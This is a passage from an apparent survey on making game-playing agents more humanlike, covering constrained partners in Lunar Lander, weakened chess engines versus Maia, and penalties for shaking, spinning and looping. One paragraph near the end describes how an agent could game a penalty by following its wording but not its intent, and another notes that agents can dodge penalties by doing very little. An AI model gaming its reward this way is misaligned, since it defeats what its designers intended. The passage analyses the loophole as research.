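Simmons and colleagues then trained an agent to work the main engine alongside the constrained partners, and compared it with agents from three other training methods. Their agent averaged 203 points with new partners of the constrained type and 267 with partners from the other methods, whereas the other agents scored lower with unfamiliar types than with familiar ones. But the constrained partners were the hardest for every agent, so part of its improvement came from having easier partners. With the same unfamiliar partners, their agent was level with two of the others and about 27 points ahead of the third.

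All of these partners were simulated. In a planned study, 100 people will play alone and with each of the four types of agent. The study should show whether practice with constrained partners makes an agent a better teammate for people, and whether tests between agents predict how well those agents work with people. It will not show which limit matters, because the conditions don't remove the limits one at a time.

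### Mistakes in chess

In chess, carrying out a move is easy, so nearly all errors come from choosing a bad one. Chess engines are far stronger than people, so programmers have long weakened them to give people a fair game. Do these weakened engines make the kinds of mistakes people make?

The simplest way to weaken a chess engine is to replace some of its moves with random legal ones, which is the equivalent of uniformly random action noise. A position has about 35 legal moves on average, so a random move has roughly a 3% chance of matching the one a person played. Suppose an engine chooses the same move as a person in 40% of positions. If a fifth of its moves become random, its match rate falls to 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 3%, or about 33%. Random moves can therefore lower the engine's results to a human level while making it less likely to choose the moves a person would.

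McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested two less crude methods. They limited how many moves ahead the engine Stockfish could look, and they used earlier training versions of Leela, an engine that learns by playing itself. They then compared the engines' moves with those people made in online games, using nine groups of about 500,000 positions each, sorted by the players' skill ratings.

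Neither method produced an engine that played like people of a particular strength. According to Microsoft's *The human side of AI for chess*, the version of Stockfish that looked five moves ahead matched just under 35% of the moves of players rated 1100, who are weaker than average, and just over 35% for players rated 1900. Stronger versions of Stockfish generally predicted moves better, even those of weak players. Leela matched more moves than Stockfish, but each version did about equally well at every rating.

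McIlroy-Young and colleagues developed Maia, a program that learned from human games to predict the move a person would play. Each of its nine versions was trained on games at one level and was best at predicting players near that level. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives Maia's match rate at a rating of 1100 as over 50%. Maia's lowest match rate for any combination of version and rating was 46%, about as high as the best rate of any Stockfish or Leela version.

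An engine that plays random moves might lose a piece as often as a club player does, but it could give away its queen in a position where no club player would, then find a brilliant combination on the next move. People's mistakes depend on the position. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a second network to predict when a person was about to make a serious mistake, and the network did much better than simpler methods. This approach couldn't predict an engine's random mistakes, which are equally likely in easy and difficult positions.

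People's moves also depend on the clock. *Maia-2* (2024) introduced a single model for all skill levels, and *Chessformer* (2026) introduced the latest version, Maia-3. CSSLab's *Maia3 5M*, the developers' description of the smallest model, gives a match rate of 57.1% for the Maia-3 family, on different test positions from the original Maia's. In November 2026, *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) reported a model that also uses the players' remaining time. It beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players were very short of time. Shuffling the clock data removed 4.3 of those 4.92 points. The new model had an advantage because Maia-3's training excluded moves made in time trouble, but the shuffling test shows that it was using the clock.

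*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that the same amateur may choose different moves in the same position. A match rate therefore cannot reach 100%. A program can also raise its match rate by varying its moves less than people do. If people play one move 60% of the time and another 40%, a program that always plays the first matches 60% of their moves, while one that mixes the two in the same proportions matches only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) found that training Maia-2 further on individual players raised its match rate by only 0.5%, and concludes that the rate is a poor measure of style.

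### Penalties for shaking, spinning and looping

Noise makes precise behaviour unreliable. A researcher can instead leave the controls exact and take away reward when an agent behaves unlike a person, as the fatigue rule did in the Mario experiments.

Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Like RL*, penalised two habits of agents in three-dimensional games: rapidly switching between left and right, and spinning on the spot. They measured shaking over the agent's last eight sideways or turning actions. The cost is the number of switches between left and right, ignoring pauses, divided by seven, the highest number possible. Each complete turn adds one to the spinning cost. If r is the game's reward and C the total cost, the agent learns from:

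r′ = r − ΛC, with Λ = W / (1 + e^(−(V − V₀)/h))

V is the agent's recent average score, V₀ is a target score, W is the maximum penalty weight, and h sets how gradually the weight rises. While the agent plays badly, Λ is close to zero, so the agent can learn freely. At the target score, Λ is half of W. The researchers suggest a target of 80% of the best score without penalties.

The researchers tested this in Banana Collector, where agents gather yellow bananas and avoid blue ones. A fixed penalty nearly eliminated shaking, but the agent spun about as much as an unpenalised agent by the end of training and had the lowest score. Agents with adjustable penalties rarely shook or spun and scored almost as well as the unpenalised agent. They outscored the eight people whose 80 games served as a comparison, but resembled them in the two penalised habits. The version that shook least did so about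 as much as the people.

Ho and colleagues found that the penalty made the agent's score fluctuate in a game about finding a hidden platform, where looking around is useful. When the agent did well, the penalty grew and discouraged it from looking around, so its score fell again.

Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, tried a more general penalty that does not require defining shaking or spinning. A neural network sorts screen images into a limited number of states, and the agent is penalised for returning to a state it visited in the last eight steps, but not for staying in the same state. Lin argues that it is easier to identify clearly non-human behaviour than to define all human behaviour.

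In 14 games, penalising particular actions reduced measured unnatural behaviour by 84% to nearly 100%. Loop detection reduced it by more than half in ten games, but by less than 10% in three. Scores fell in nine games with the action penalty and in eight with loop detection. In one maze, both penalties cut unnatural behaviour by about 99%, but the average score fell from 16.6 to 2.1 with the action penalty and to zero with loop detection. An agent can avoid either penalty by doing very little. Lin did not compare the agents with people in this test, so the reductions show only that the agents did less of the measured behaviour.

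### Comparing noise with penalties

Noise in the environment limits an agent whatever it has learned. At a stickiness of 0.25, no policy can make ten independent changes of action, each with a one-frame window, more than about 6% of the time. A penalty doesn't guarantee such a limit. If a perfectly timed press earns 100 points and incurs a fatigue penalty of five, the agent will make it every time, on exactly the right frame. The penalty reduces how often an agent presses without making any press less precise. It also applies only during training, so the finished agent may still shake in a situation it has not met before. A strict rule, such as the ban on rapid key changes in the A* version of Mario, does guarantee a limit on speed.

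Noise has little effect on an agent that can average it out or correct it immediately. If each observation of Mario's position has an independent random error of eight pixels, an agent with a memory can average 16 observations while he stands still and reduce the error to two pixels. Noise in the controls does not average out this way, but an agent without a delay can cancel most of the resulting drift, as in the example of the character that had to stay on a line. Its constant tiny corrections might look even less human than its play without noise. A delay makes those corrections late, and a refractory period or a penalty for changing keys makes them less frequent.

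A penalty can fail when an agent follows its wording but not its intent. Under Ho and colleagues' definition, an agent that taps left, waits for seven actions and then taps right is not penalized, because the two taps never fall within the same eight actions. It could keep this up indefinitely, reversing direction every 0.64 seconds in Banana Collector. It could also turn almost all the way round and then turn back without incurring the spin penalty. Ho and colleagues do not report either trick, but a penalty gives agents an incentive to find them. Noise does not depend on a list of forbidden habits, but for the same reason it cannot prevent a particular one. For example, an agent can still spin smoothly under sticky actions, since repeating a turn only continues it.

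To set the amount of noise, a researcher needs to know how widely people's inputs scatter in the same task, and how the scatter changes with speed, practice and fatigue. To set a penalty, the researcher needs a record of how often people show the habit in question, and a weight that suits the scale of the game's rewards. Modeling errors of choice requires knowing which mistakes people make in which situations. Maia learned this from about 12 million games per skill level.

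Simmons and colleagues took their delays and thresholds from laboratory studies rather than from people playing Lunar Lander. The constrained agents matched people well on the average length of a side-thruster press, but their main-engine presses were too short. The average length of a main-engine press also varied less between agents (a standard deviation of 49 milliseconds) than between people (171 milliseconds). Laboratory averages can make agents react roughly like people without making them vary as much as real players do.
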